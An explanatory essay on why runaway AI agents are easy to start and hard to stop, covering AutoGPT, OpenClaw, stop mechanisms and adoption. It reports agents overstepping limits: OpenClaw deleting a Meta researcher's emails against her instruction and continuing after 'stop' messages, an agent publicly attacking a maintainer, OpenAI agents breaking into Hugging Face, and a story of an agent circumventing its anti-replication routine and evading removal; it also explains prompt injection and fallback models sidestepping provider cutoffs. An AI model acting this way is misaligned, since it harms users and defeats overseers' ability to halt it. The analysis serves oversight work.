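# Why a runaway AI agent may be easy to start and hard to stop

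## What a runaway agent is and what stopping it involves

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, each time carrying out the action specified in the model's output. A runaway agent keeps taking harmful or unwanted actions after the person or organisation in charge would want it to stop. AI agents came to wide attention in 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source project by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, and commercial products now use the same basic design.

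People disagree about how hard a runaway agent is to stop. Some think the controls that administrators already use are enough, provided someone sets them up, because an agent is a computer program and operating systems have always had ways of ending programs. Others reply that an agent's activity is rarely confined to one program. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, argues that many actors share control over an agent and that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Judging between these views requires knowing what an agent consists of.

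### One cycle of an agent

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) AutoGPT's *Introduction* describes the loop in much the same way. At every turn the model chooses the next action, and the program adds the outcome to the next prompt, which is the text it sends to the model.

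The forum post *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* reconstructs AutoGPT's prompts and shows a full cycle, run by hand through GPT-4, the OpenAI model AutoGPT relied on. The goal was to write a short story about flowers. AutoGPT places any such goal inside a long, fixed instruction, which Weng (2023) reproduced in an early survey of agents. The instruction gives the model a name and a role, requires it to make decisions "without seeking user assistance", and lists twenty commands it may request, including searching Google, writing and deleting files, running a Python program, sending a tweet and starting another agent. The model must reply in JSON, a rigid text format that software can read, with one part for "thoughts" and another for a single command.

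On the first pass GPT-4 returned a plan to research the meanings of flowers, think up some plots, draft and edit the story, make a cover image, and tweet the result to the user. Nobody had asked for a tweet, but the command was on the list. GPT-4 also returned one command, to search Google for types of flowers and their meanings. In normal use AutoGPT would read that command, run the search and save the result, which here was a list of rose colours and what each stands for. That list and the earlier exchange go into the next prompt, which requests another command. On the second pass GPT-4 requested a new agent, the "Idea Generator", to suggest a story.

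The cycle repeats until the model's reply contains the command "task complete", which lets the program shut down, until the user interrupts it, or until the user's OpenAI account runs out of money.

An agent on a long run needs a memory outside the model. In *Decoding Auto-GPT*, Grootendorst describes how AutoGPT provided one. The program converts the text of each step into a list of numbers and stores it in a database it can search by similarity. It also has GPT-4 summarize the steps so far and adds the summary to the next prompt. After a few dozen cycles, the model is therefore working largely from a summary of what the agent has done.

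Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, list five properties of Auto-GPT-style agents. The agent receives only a high-level goal at the start, with no step-by-step guidance. It writes out thoughts, a plan and self-criticism at every step, can use a new tool after a short instruction and a few examples, keeps a long-term memory, and needs little adaptation to a new task. The first property matters most for stopping the agent. Unless its framework makes it wait for approval, the agent goes on to the next step even if its user walks away, whereas a chatbot would fall idle.

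*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, still places the same loop "at the heart of every AI agent". A turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, but OpenAI notes that the main product is often the code the agent has already written or edited on the user's machine.

### The model and the program

The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. During the forum author's night with GPT-4, a person took the place of that software, and the model's requests had no effect until that person acted on them.

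*Technical Dive Into AutoGPT*, by sudoapps, shows how AutoGPT's code turns a model's reply into an action. It extracts the command's name and details from the reply, matches the name to a piece of code, and runs that code. If it cannot read the reply, nothing happens. Yang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they tested several models as shopping agents in a simulated store with over a million Amazon products. Vicuna never produced a reply in the required format, so its agent bought nothing and scored zero.

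The agent framework is the software around the model, meaning the loop, the memory, the tools and the permissions. Developers also call it a "harness" or "scaffold". The tools are the actions that the framework offers. AutoGPT's list of twenty limits the model only loosely, because with the tools for writing a file and running a Python file, a model can request more or less anything that Python can do on that computer.

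Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent use an account or service. According to *Auto-GPT*, the 2023 installation guide from the project's publisher, Significant Gravitas, users pasted their OpenAI key and keys for any other services they wanted the agent to use into a settings file. The framework runs on a host machine. AutoGPT usually ran on the user's own computer and stored its memory there by default. For tasks with high security needs, Significant Gravitas recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

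GPT-4 ran remotely rather than on that computer. Each cycle sent text to OpenAI, the model provider, which charged the user's account and returned a reply. A provider can therefore cut off an agent's access to the model by refusing its requests. It cannot do this when the agent uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

The operator is whoever launched the agent and can change its permissions. A student trying out AutoGPT at home is both the operator and the user. In a company, the operator and user are often different people, and the employee who sees something going wrong may lack the access to stop the agent.

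### What counts as running away

A runaway agent is one that keeps taking harmful or unwanted actions after its operator would want it to stop. This can happen before the operator notices anything, and the agent doesn't need to intend anything, just as a runaway car with a stuck accelerator has no intentions.

Some causes of runaway behavior are mundane. In April 2023, the blogger Zvi reported in *On AutoGPT* that the program tended to get distracted, confused or caught in a loop, repeating steps without making progress. Loops remain a problem, and GitHub gives users of its Copilot command-line agent a setting that caps the number of steps the agent takes by itself, "to avoid infinite loops".

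An agent can also misread its goal. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, a computer science student describes asking AutoGPT to find a well-rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. The agent's task list included reserving the table with the student's email address, and it made the booking, though the student had not asked for one. AgentGPT, a rival framework with fewer abilities, returned a list of restaurants when given the same request, so the harm a misreading can do depends a good deal on the tools the agent can use.

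Such errors were common in the shopping experiment by Yang and colleagues. Across 50 shopping instructions, the GPT-4 agent made a purchase in 68% of cases, and only about 35% of those purchases matched the instruction. The weaker GPT-3.5 agent made a purchase in 86% of cases, and 14% of those purchases were correct. Yang and colleagues remark that a real shopper might well prefer no purchase to a wrong one. The test was small and used 2023 models, so its error rates are weak evidence about today's agents, but an agent can still act on a mistake as readily as on a correct reading.

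Drift happens more slowly. In the flower story, GPT-4 wrote the prompt for the "Idea Generator" but left out the search results the plan was based on. Summaries of earlier steps also lose detail. Over many cycles, these small losses can take an agent far from its goal, even though each step looks reasonable compared with the one before.

A hijacked agent follows instructions from someone other than its user. Web pages and search results enter the prompt as text, just as the user's goal does, so a stranger who controls a page can plant a command that the model may act on. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Attackers can also use add-on code. Significant Gravitas warned AutoGPT's users that a plugin could run any Python code, including code to steal their keys.

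Deliberate misuse by an intruder or a rogue employee fits the definition well enough, since the organisation that owns the agent would stop it if it knew. Misuse by the operator is harder to fit. Zvi describes ChaosGPT, whose creator gave it the explicit goals of causing mayhem, sowing distrust and destroying the human race, and presumably did not want it to stop. In such cases, the test has to be whether someone else with a right to cut the agent off, such as the model provider or the owner of the system under attack, would want it stopped.

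### Pausing, throttling, halting and undoing

"Stopping" an agent can mean several things, and the differences matter once it has begun to do damage. Pausing it suspends the loop but keeps the memory, the credentials and the place in the task so that it can carry on later. Throttling it lets it continue more slowly or with fewer permissions. Unlike a throttle, a cap on the total number of steps, like GitHub's, lets the agent run at full speed until it reaches the cap.

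Halting an agent means ending its activity. The operator can try this with a stop message, which reaches the model as text and works only if the model follows it, or with a process stop, which ends the agent's program from outside. "Kill switch" is a loose name for any mechanism that halts an agent or model on command, wherever the mechanism acts. A halt can be temporary. According to AutoGPT's user guide, users can resume an agent later, so closing the program but leaving its saved state and keys in place still allows a restart.

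Stopping an agent abruptly can itself do harm. If an agent moving customer records between databases has deleted a record from the first but not yet written it to the second, an instant halt loses the record. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", meaning one in which the halted system does no further harm, including harm from the halt itself. Perez objects that the law rarely specifies what counts as a safe state.

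Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. That takes separate work, and AutoGPT's commands show how much the difficulty varies. A web search leaves almost nothing to undo. An overwritten file can be restored if somebody kept a copy. The operator can delete a tweet, but people have already read it.

### A rough formula for the damage

The parts of the problem fit into a single line. It is a simplification made for this discussion and comes from no source:

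damage = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt) + effects that continue after the halt

The time it takes to stop a runaway agent, measured from its first harmful action, has three parts. Time to notice lasts until someone with a reason to act knows that something is wrong. Time to decide lasts from then until someone with the power to stop the agent chooses to do so. Time to halt lasts from that choice until the agent's activity ends, including anything it has already started elsewhere, such as scheduled jobs or messages waiting to go out.

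Suppose an agent that maintains a shop's product listings starts entering 5 wrong prices a minute. The owner notices after 20 minutes, spends 5 minutes deciding whether to stop it, and needs 2 more to find the right window and end the program. By then the agent has also queued 30 wrong prices for another system to process. The total is 5 × (20 + 5 + 2) + 30, or 165 wrong prices.

A kill switch that worked instantly would prevent 10 of the changes. Noticing the trouble in half the time would prevent 50, and emptying the queue would prevent 30. If the owner throttled the agent to one change a minute on first noticing the trouble, then took the same 7 minutes to decide and halt it, the total would fall to 137.

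This ranking depends on the numbers in the example. If an alarm caught the first wrong price within six seconds and triggered the halt automatically, nearly all the harm done before the agent ended would occur during the two minutes of halting. So the example doesn't show whether halting is the hard part in practice. That depends on how long real people take to notice a problem and decide to halt the agent, and on how much real agents leave behind.

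Perez recounts an accident that followed the same pattern but did not involve AI. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past him within reach of a marked stop button. More than twenty minutes passed before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The time to halt was close to zero, so almost all of the delay came from the other two terms.

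A runaway agent's victim and its operator can also discover the problem at different times. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The formula is misleading when an agent's first action does most of the damage. Perez's examples include an agent that erases the only copy of a filesystem and one that sells off a portfolio. In both cases, most of the harm is done before any response begins, and a faster response would not undo it. Only measures taken beforehand would have helped, such as a backup, a withheld permission, or a requirement that a person approve the step.

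It also misleads when harm accelerates, because it assumes a constant rate. An agent that can start other agents, as AutoGPT's could, can do harm at a rising rate, and each minute of delay in halting it then does more harm than the last. If the rate r changes with time t, the first term becomes the integral of r(t) from the first harmful action to the halt. Suppose the pricing agent starts at 5 wrong changes a minute and its rate doubles every 10 minutes. Over the same 27 minutes it makes about 397 wrong changes instead of 135, with about 61 of them in the last two minutes instead of 10.

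## Why agents are easy to start and quick to spread

Starting an AI agent has become much easier since 2023, so people now make quick decisions about its setup, such as which accounts to connect and whether to leave it running overnight. Months later, those decisions partly determine how much harm a runaway agent does before someone stops it.

### What it takes to start an agent

To run AutoGPT in the spring of 2023, a user had to download the code, set up a programming environment and supply the key to a paid OpenAI account. The program then asked for a name, a role and a main objective, with up to five sub-goals. The setup was harder than writing the goal. One commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a forum post from April 2023, had skimmed AutoGPT's GitHub page and reported that the vast majority of people were stuck on technical details, while those skilled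 enough to get past them got little out of the program. The commenter had also watched AutoGPT run for hours as entertainment and enjoyed seeing it go wrong.

Cost was another limit. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) that GPT-4 read and 6 cents per 1,000 that it wrote. At those rates, a cycle with a 5,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply cost 18 cents, and a hundred such cycles cost $18.

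Building a new agent framework took surprisingly little time or coding skill. BabyAGI, a similar program from the same weeks, came from a venture capitalist who didn't code. According to Zvi, the investor had the idea and got GPT-4 to write the program. *Agentized LLMs* puts the development time at about three days.

OpenClaw, the best-known personal agent of 2026, requires much less of its users. It is a free, open-source framework by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, and people talk to it through messaging apps such as Telegram. The OpenClaw README gives two commands, one that installs the software and one that opens a guided setup and installs a background service "so it stays running". According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, since version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, the setup begins by scanning the computer for existing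 ChatGPT and Claude sign-ins, keys, and locally installed models. It then sends the chosen model a test request and saves the choice. InfoQ (2026) adds that the project moved much of the remaining configuration into conversations with the agent after it starts. A user can therefore have an agent running before deciding what it should be allowed to do.

Users give OpenClaw goals through chat messages. United Nations University notes that earlier frameworks required users to write code, and describes OpenClaw as open to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message. That slightly overstates how accessible it is, since somebody still has to type the two commands, and one of the project's maintainers warned that people who don't understand a command line can't use it safely.

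An agent with no permissions is of little use, so users also give it access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what an OpenClaw agent needs to act for a user: keys for the model, credentials for the user's accounts, local files, and plugins that connect it to outside services.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

AutoGPT became popular well before it became useful. It appeared on 30 March 2023, and within weeks Zvi was describing it as number one on GitHub, the site where developers share code. He wrote that it had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he acknowledged that some people found it handy for market research.

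OpenClaw began as a weekend project, which Steinberger first published in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and then, after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, Moltbot for three days before it took its present name on 30 January 2026. By 29 January it had more than 85,000 stars on GitHub, according to *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Willison (2026) put the figure at 196,000 on 15 February, with 600 people contributing code. The count reached 247,000 on 2 March and had passed 360,000 by May, when *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* ranked the project sixth on GitHub. On these figures, the project gained about 6,500 stars a day in early February, about 3,400 a day in the second half of the month, and fewer still in the spring.

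A GitHub star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add with one click, without installing anything. Few people remove their stars when they lose interest. Someone who runs three OpenClaw agents but has no GitHub account adds nothing to the total. Star counts therefore measure attention, mostly among programmers, and are a poor measure of how many agents are running.

Counts of installations are scarcer and rougher. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article, reports that the project drew 2 million visitors and "millions of installations" within a few days. Adela (2026), in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*, also gives two million visitors to the website, for a single week. If the visitor and installation figures are both right, nearly every visitor installed the software, which is hard to believe. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies agents, provides a better guide. It cites checks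 from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet, at least 15,000 of which an attacker could take over by known methods. Such checks miss every installation that is properly hidden from outsiders, as the design intends. They can also include machines that their owners have forgotten, which matter here because nobody is watching them.

### Adoption by companies

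Large companies are adopting agents too. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, the stage after experiments and pilots. That share was 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, it stayed at 22%.

The 2026 figures come from 595 respondents at large organizations and 1,035 at smaller ones, according to McKinsey's notes. If the 595 were a random sample, chance would rarely shift the 40% by more than about 4 points either way, so a 13-point rise would probably not be due to chance. But respondents chose to answer an online survey about their own employers, and differences in who responded each year could explain some of the change.

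The survey doesn't count agents or the permissions they hold. A bank with one agent that sorts support tickets and a retailer with a thousand agents that can issue refunds would give the same answer. Use within companies looks uneven. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports from the same survey that 12% of all respondents are scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

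Financial results have not kept pace with this growth. Thirty-seven percent of respondents credited AI with some effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year before, while 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. Most expect their organizations to spend more on it anyway, though one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

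### How adoption makes stopping harder

Suppose the owner of a small shop installs OpenClaw to draft replies to customers. The standard setup installs a background service, so the agent restarts whenever the computer does and keeps running after the owner closes the window. According to the OpenClaw README, tools run directly on the host machine unless the user configures sandboxing, which confines them to an isolated area. If the owner never changes that default, the agent can reach the shop's files.

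Over the following months the owner connects the email account, the calendar and the payment service. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw works with Gmail and the payment company Stripe and has full access to the computer it runs on. The agent also picks up skills, which are small packages of code and written instructions that other users share. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of ways to test agents for weaknesses, found that the second most downloaded skill on OpenClaw's marketplace lets an agent find and add more skills by itself, so the owner may not know everything the agent can do. If something goes wrong, the owner should end the program and then also revoke each credential and inspect each skill. At five minutes each, revoking the credentials takes ten minutes if there are two and an hour if there are a dozen.

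Each of these permissions made the agent more useful, which is why people rarely take them away. Shea-Blymyer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), says more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous, and calls this "the fundamental tension."

Then the owner starts leaving the agent to work overnight, as many early users wanted to do. According to *Agents Unleashed*, Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists looked for a separate computer to run their agents around the clock. If an agent makes a mistake at 3 a.m., it can keep building on it until the owner wakes up. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat warns that a system that is 95% accurate on single steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty. If errors at each step are independent, the chance of getting all twenty right is about 36% (0.95 to the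 twentieth power). Anadkat was speaking in February 2026, and better models raise this figure. At 99% accuracy per step, it is 82%. Many of the users Goldman describes check their agents' logs and step in often. They notice problems sooner, but they lose much of the convenience that made them want an agent.

After half a year, the agent answers customers and reorders stock, and the owner no longer does either by hand. If the agent is stopped now, orders pile up. Some companies face this problem on a larger scale. McKinsey found that nearly three-quarters of its "high performers", the 6% of respondents who report the largest gains from AI, had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Among respondents at organizations using AI, 14% said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. If the people who used to do a job have left,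 there may be nobody to take over when the agent stops. But two-thirds reported little or no change in employment, and the questions covered AI in general, so the evidence for this step is weaker than for the steps about defaults and permissions.

The shop owner can switch off the shop's own computer, but nobody can switch off all OpenClaw installations at once. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw, the project can publish a corrected version, but each owner has to install it. A company that runs agents for customers on its own servers can shut them all down itself. For OpenClaw, model providers come closest to having that control, but its setup now also offers locally installed models, which no provider can cut off. Even one person with several installations can lose track of them. *ocm*, a management tool on Steinberger's GitHub account, describes OpenClaw as "easy to start once" but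 messier for anyone who wants to be sure what is running.

The shop owner could have guarded against these problems by turning on sandboxing, keeping a list of credentials, and practising a day without the agent. Large companies already keep inventories of their software and issue credentials that expire, and they can do the same for agents. Separate installations also help, because one owner's badly written instruction doesn't spread to everyone else's agent. Each problem here has a known remedy, which supports the view that ordinary controls suffice. But the remedies take effort at the start, when the agent seems harmless, and the easy setup doesn't require most of them.

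### Whether it was wise to build weak agents early

Some of this was foreseeable in 2023, when people argued about whether to encourage projects like AutoGPT. Zvi was in favour. He would have preferred that nobody turn language models into agents, but he thought people were clearly going to do it. If they waited, models would keep improving and the first real agents would be powerful from the start, which he called an "agent overhang". He argued that making agents out of weak models would expose their faults while the damage was still small, giving everyone "fire alarms" and a chance to correct course.

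The argument needs two things to happen: weak agents have to produce warnings, and people have to act on them.

According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and a second wave began before the project had finished merging fixes for the first. In February, Willison described an apparent OpenClaw agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Another OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta.

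These warnings seem to have done more to improve the software than to slow its spread. The project fixed flaws, and version 2.0 blocks a network installation that would leave the agent open to strangers without a password or other check, though it still leaves sandboxing off by default. In March, China's government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks. But OpenClaw's stars more than quadrupled between late January and May, while the advisories were arriving. The rising number of advisories doesn't prove that the software got worse, because it also depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws.

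Software engineers got the gradual introduction to agents that Zvi had hoped for, with years of practice. Aaron Levie, the head of the cloud company Box, told Goldman that delegating work to a coding agent had looked futuristic two years earlier and was now standard. For the wider public, agents arrived in about ten weeks. United Nations University attributes this rapid arrival to software that acts on standing instructions rather than to smarter models. Capable models existed before there was a convenient framework for using them as agents, which is a small overhang of the kind that Zvi wanted to avoid.

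He also predicted that prompt injection would be a major problem, and that at least one system would be widely used when it "really, really shouldn't have been". OpenClaw fits both descriptions well. He predicted that by the end of 2023 agents built on GPT models would be loose on the internet with no mechanism for shutting them down. He was probably wrong about that, since OpenAI could in principle have cut them off.

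In "Agentic Mess", a short story developed at the eighth AI Safety Camp, open-source agents become popular because they are useful for tasks such as finding savings in bank statements, teaching Spanish and handling orders for small firms. They begin passing work to one another. A small group then builds an agent that improves its own code. The group adds a routine to stop the agent from running copies of itself, tests it in a closed environment and connects it to the network of other agents. The agent treats the routine as a bug and works around it. When a developer turns off the server, copies elsewhere keep sending results. People hunt down the copies, but those best at hiding survive, and eventually nobody can remove them.

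The group behind the story offered it as an example rather than a prediction, and noted that it would become implausible if early agents disappointed their users and the excitement faded. That is roughly what happened with AutoGPT. OpenClaw then made the first half of the story plausible again. It has a marketplace of skills, agents that can extend themselves, and a social network for agents called Moltbook. *Agents Unleashed* credits Moltbook with over a million agent accounts, though at first the site could not check whether a poster was an agent. OpenClaw does not fit the second half of the story, because it spread through people choosing to install it. An agent that copies itself and evades removal would be much harder to stop than half a million separately owned programs.

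The writer Sarah Constantin doubted that such agents were the dangerous kind. According to Zvi's summary, she agreed that a sufficiently powerful AI pursuing its own goals would threaten humanity and would probably be impossible to stop. But she thought it would need a causal model of the world and the ability to keep the same goal when its way of describing the world changes. She thought AutoGPT had neither, expected no such system in the 2020s and probably none in the 2030s, and considered the financial incentive to build one fairly weak. Zvi replied that better frameworks could keep an agent on its goal about as well as people keep to theirs, and that any good enough model of the world would include causes. He was most confident that she was wrong about the financial incentive.

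The rush to adopt agents supports Zvi's view on that last point, although a company can profit from an agent that drafts emails without paying anyone to build the kind Constantin had in mind. Her main claim is about a later date and a larger danger, so events up to 2026 can't settle it. It also offers limited reassurance about runaway agents, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 whether or not they had the properties she listed.

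Somebody may also give an agent a harmful goal on purpose. ChaosGPT, the version of AutoGPT told to destroy humanity, looked up nuclear weapons and posted insulting tweets about people. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs* who watched the video said it wandered around its goal without making progress. Zvi thought it answered the old question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity: somebody will tell it to. One commenter wanted the creator prosecuted, and another compared launching such an agent to rolling a boulder down a hill, which is already a crime if it could have hurt someone. A third argued that the goal hardly matters, because a capable enough agent told to make cookies would be just as dangerous.

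That last argument is about agents far stronger than AutoGPT. With weaker ones, the operator's intentions matter. An operator whose agent goes wrong by accident wants it to stop, so a warning helps. Someone who starts a harmful agent on purpose will ignore the warning, so others have to stop it. If the agent runs on a locally installed model, those others are the owners of the machines, networks and accounts it uses.

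## Whether a simple interrupt stops an agent

A simple interrupt stopped the earliest agents. Someone running AutoGPT on a home computer in 2023 could end the run by pressing Ctrl-C, and had several other options if that failed. Agents like OpenClaw, which people direct through a chat app, can be harder to interrupt because a message telling the agent to stop may sit in a queue while it keeps working.

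### Stopping AutoGPT on one computer

After each reply from the model, AutoGPT normally showed the user the requested command and waited for permission to run it. According to AutoGPT's package page, entering "y" authorized that one command, "y -5" authorized the next five, and "n" ended the program. Refusing a command prevented any harm it would have done, since it had not yet run. A user who entered "y -50" gave up the chance to refuse each of the next fifty commands before it ran.

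In continuous mode, AutoGPT ran without asking the user to approve each action. Its user guide advises against the mode because it "may cause your AI to run forever" or take actions the user would not usually authorize. Users could cap the number of cycles, and they could press Ctrl-C to stop the agent sooner.

Ctrl-C makes the operating system send the program an interrupt signal. A program can respond in its own way, for example by saving its state before it exits, and a frozen program may not respond at all. The user can then force it to quit with Task Manager on Windows or a kill command on Mac or Linux. Neither method involves the model. If GPT-4 is halfway through a reply on a remote server when AutoGPT stops, no program remains to carry out the reply.

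The student who tried AutoGPT for The New Atlantis was alarmed by the warning about continuous mode and used a cruder method, deleting everything that had come with AutoGPT and restarting the computer, which ends every program running on it.

Users could also cut the agent off from the model by revoking the OpenAI key. The program kept running, but its next request failed and it received no more commands. A spending limit had the same effect without anyone having to act, but it controlled the damage much less well than the bill, because the agent could run for a very long time before reaching it. The student's bill for a couple of hours was less than 20 cents, and at that rate a $10 limit would have allowed about a hundred hours. With long prompts costing 18 cents a cycle, it would have allowed 55 cycles.

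All these methods worked because AutoGPT was usually one program on one machine, with one key to one provider. The model could act only through that program, so ending the program stopped the agent, apart from anything it had already started elsewhere. The user was often at the keyboard. By default, AutoGPT also let the agent read and write files only in a single folder, which limited the damage it could do before the user stopped it.

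### Cutting off an agent from the provider's side

OpenAI could have stopped an AutoGPT agent too, by banning the user's account. In 2023, this made some people modestly optimistic. A later version of AutoGPT might break into a supercomputer or trick IT staff by email, and might even obtain more API keys and start copies of itself. But every copy would still need a reply from OpenAI at each step, so OpenAI could stop them all by refusing to answer. To keep going, the agent would have to take over OpenAI itself. On this view, the first serious accident with such agents would probably be survivable, but frightening enough to make governments act.

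The argument does not cover agents that run on open-weight models. A company that hosts such a model can refuse an agent's requests, but the operator can run the same model on another host.

Even with a single provider, somebody has to work out which requests come from the agent. One reader of the 2023 argument asked whether anyone would know that the culprit was an instance of AutoGPT. An agent using stolen keys sends its requests through other people's accounts. If the provider can't tell these requests from legitimate ones, it has to refuse all requests to stop the agent.

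Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in June 2026, although no runaway agent was involved. The US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, and that full access returned 19 days later. Perez also cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. A provider can evidently stop a model everywhere quickly, but doing so also cuts off all its legitimate users.

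Agents also depend less on one provider than they did in 2023. OpenClaw users can list fallback models, and if one is unavailable, the framework tries the next. The February release notes from OpenClaw (2026) describe a fix that keeps an agent trying the models on this list when its main model stays unavailable. This is useful during an outage, but if the framework treats a deliberate refusal the same way, a provider that cuts the agent off may only move it to a competitor's model or to one on the user's own machine.

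### How a stop message differs from a process stop

AutoGPT's approval prompt gave users two ways to object. If the user entered "n", the program exited. If the user typed a comment such as "please don't do that", the program passed it to the model as feedback, and what happened next depended on the model's reply. The difference is harder to see in a chat app, where people type everything into the same box.

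A message telling an agent to stop may have to wait if the agent is already working. OpenClaw's documentation describes several modes for handling messages that arrive during a run. In the "followup" and "collect" modes, a message waits until the current run ends, when the agent may already have finished the work the user wanted to stop. In "steer" mode, the framework adds the message to the prompt before it next calls the model. In "interrupt" mode, any new message aborts the run. OpenClaw warns that a "queued" notice does not mean the message has changed the active run. According to Replit's *Message Queue* guide, its commercial coding agent also holds queued messages until the active turn finishes, but a Stop button interrupts the turn.

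If the message reaches the model, it is one instruction among many in the prompt. A current model will probably obey a clear request to stop, but the framework does not guarantee that it will.

An instruction given earlier can also disappear. When a session grows too long for the model to take in, OpenClaw condenses the older parts, much as AutoGPT did, in a process developers call compaction. According to OpenClaw's documentation, quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), it "summarizes older conversation into a compact summary entry". TechBriefly adds that some users have reported losing days of context without warning. An instruction such as "ask me first" survives only if the summary includes it. AutoGPT's approval prompt was part of the program, so compaction could not remove it.

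### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. For weeks she had tested it on what she called a toy inbox, where it suggested emails to archive or delete. In February 2026 she started using it on her real inbox. According to her posts, quoted by Willison (2026) in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, she asked it to check this inbox too and make suggestions, but "don't action until I tell you to."

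The agent began deleting emails while Yue was away from the computer with only her phone. Willison describes her screenshot of the chat, which shows a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, with a comment calling it the "nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01, wrote "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands.

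The Meta AI director ran to the Mac mini to stop the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that she later told the agent she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host." So killing the processes worked once she could reach the machine.

Reports disagree about the damage. TechBriefly reports 200 emails, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports "hundreds", and IBTimes UK reports thousands. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, which is hard to reconcile with Yue stopping it while it was still working. The comment in the screenshot uses the word "trash", and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

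Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and, within about a minute, decided to stop the agent. According to the timestamps in the screenshot, at least two more minutes passed before she gave up trying to stop it from her phone, and she still had to get to the computer. The delay was mostly in halting the agent, unlike in the escalator accident near Boston.

### Her explanation and other people's

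Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered a summary, which left out her original instruction. This would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new.

Another user on X suggested that OpenClaw's standing instructions to be proactive had overridden hers. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something, and that she had not figured that part out.

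Someone else told her that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reported the reply, found it strange that she never tried the word by itself, and wondered whether the whole story was real. The coverage does rest on her posts and screenshots, but OpenClaw's code shows why the software would have behaved much as she described.

At the time, OpenClaw halted a run when it received a message consisting solely of "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's four messages matched any of these. Capital letters made no difference, but because of the extra word in "STOP OPENCLAW", the framework would have handled it as an ordinary message. This explanation is an inference from the code and the screenshot, and Yue did not offer it herself.

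Her queue settings determined what happened to her messages next. OpenSoul, apparently an offshoot of OpenClaw, has what looks like an older copy of the documentation, which lists "collect" as the default. If Yue's installation used that default, her messages waited for the run to end, so the model couldn't have ignored them while it was deleting her emails because it hadn't received them. This is less certain than the point about the word list, because the copy may not match the version she was running.

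### What OpenClaw changed

Within about two days, OpenClaw extended the list from six words and phrases to twenty in a code change titled *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) announced the new version in the same issue that covered the reaction to Yue's post. Two of the additions were "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which Yue had typed. The framework also began ignoring punctuation at the end of a message, because before that even "stop!" would apparently have failed.

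The first draft of the change deliberately left out "do not do that" and included a test that the phrase would not stop anything. The released version added the phrase, along with stop words in other languages. Three of Yue's four messages, all except the one that was a question, would therefore halt the run today.

When the framework finds a phrase on the list, it aborts the current run and clears the messages queued behind it, without involving the model. This gives the user something close to a process stop from inside the chat. It is weaker than an actual process stop because it depends on the framework still working and receiving messages.

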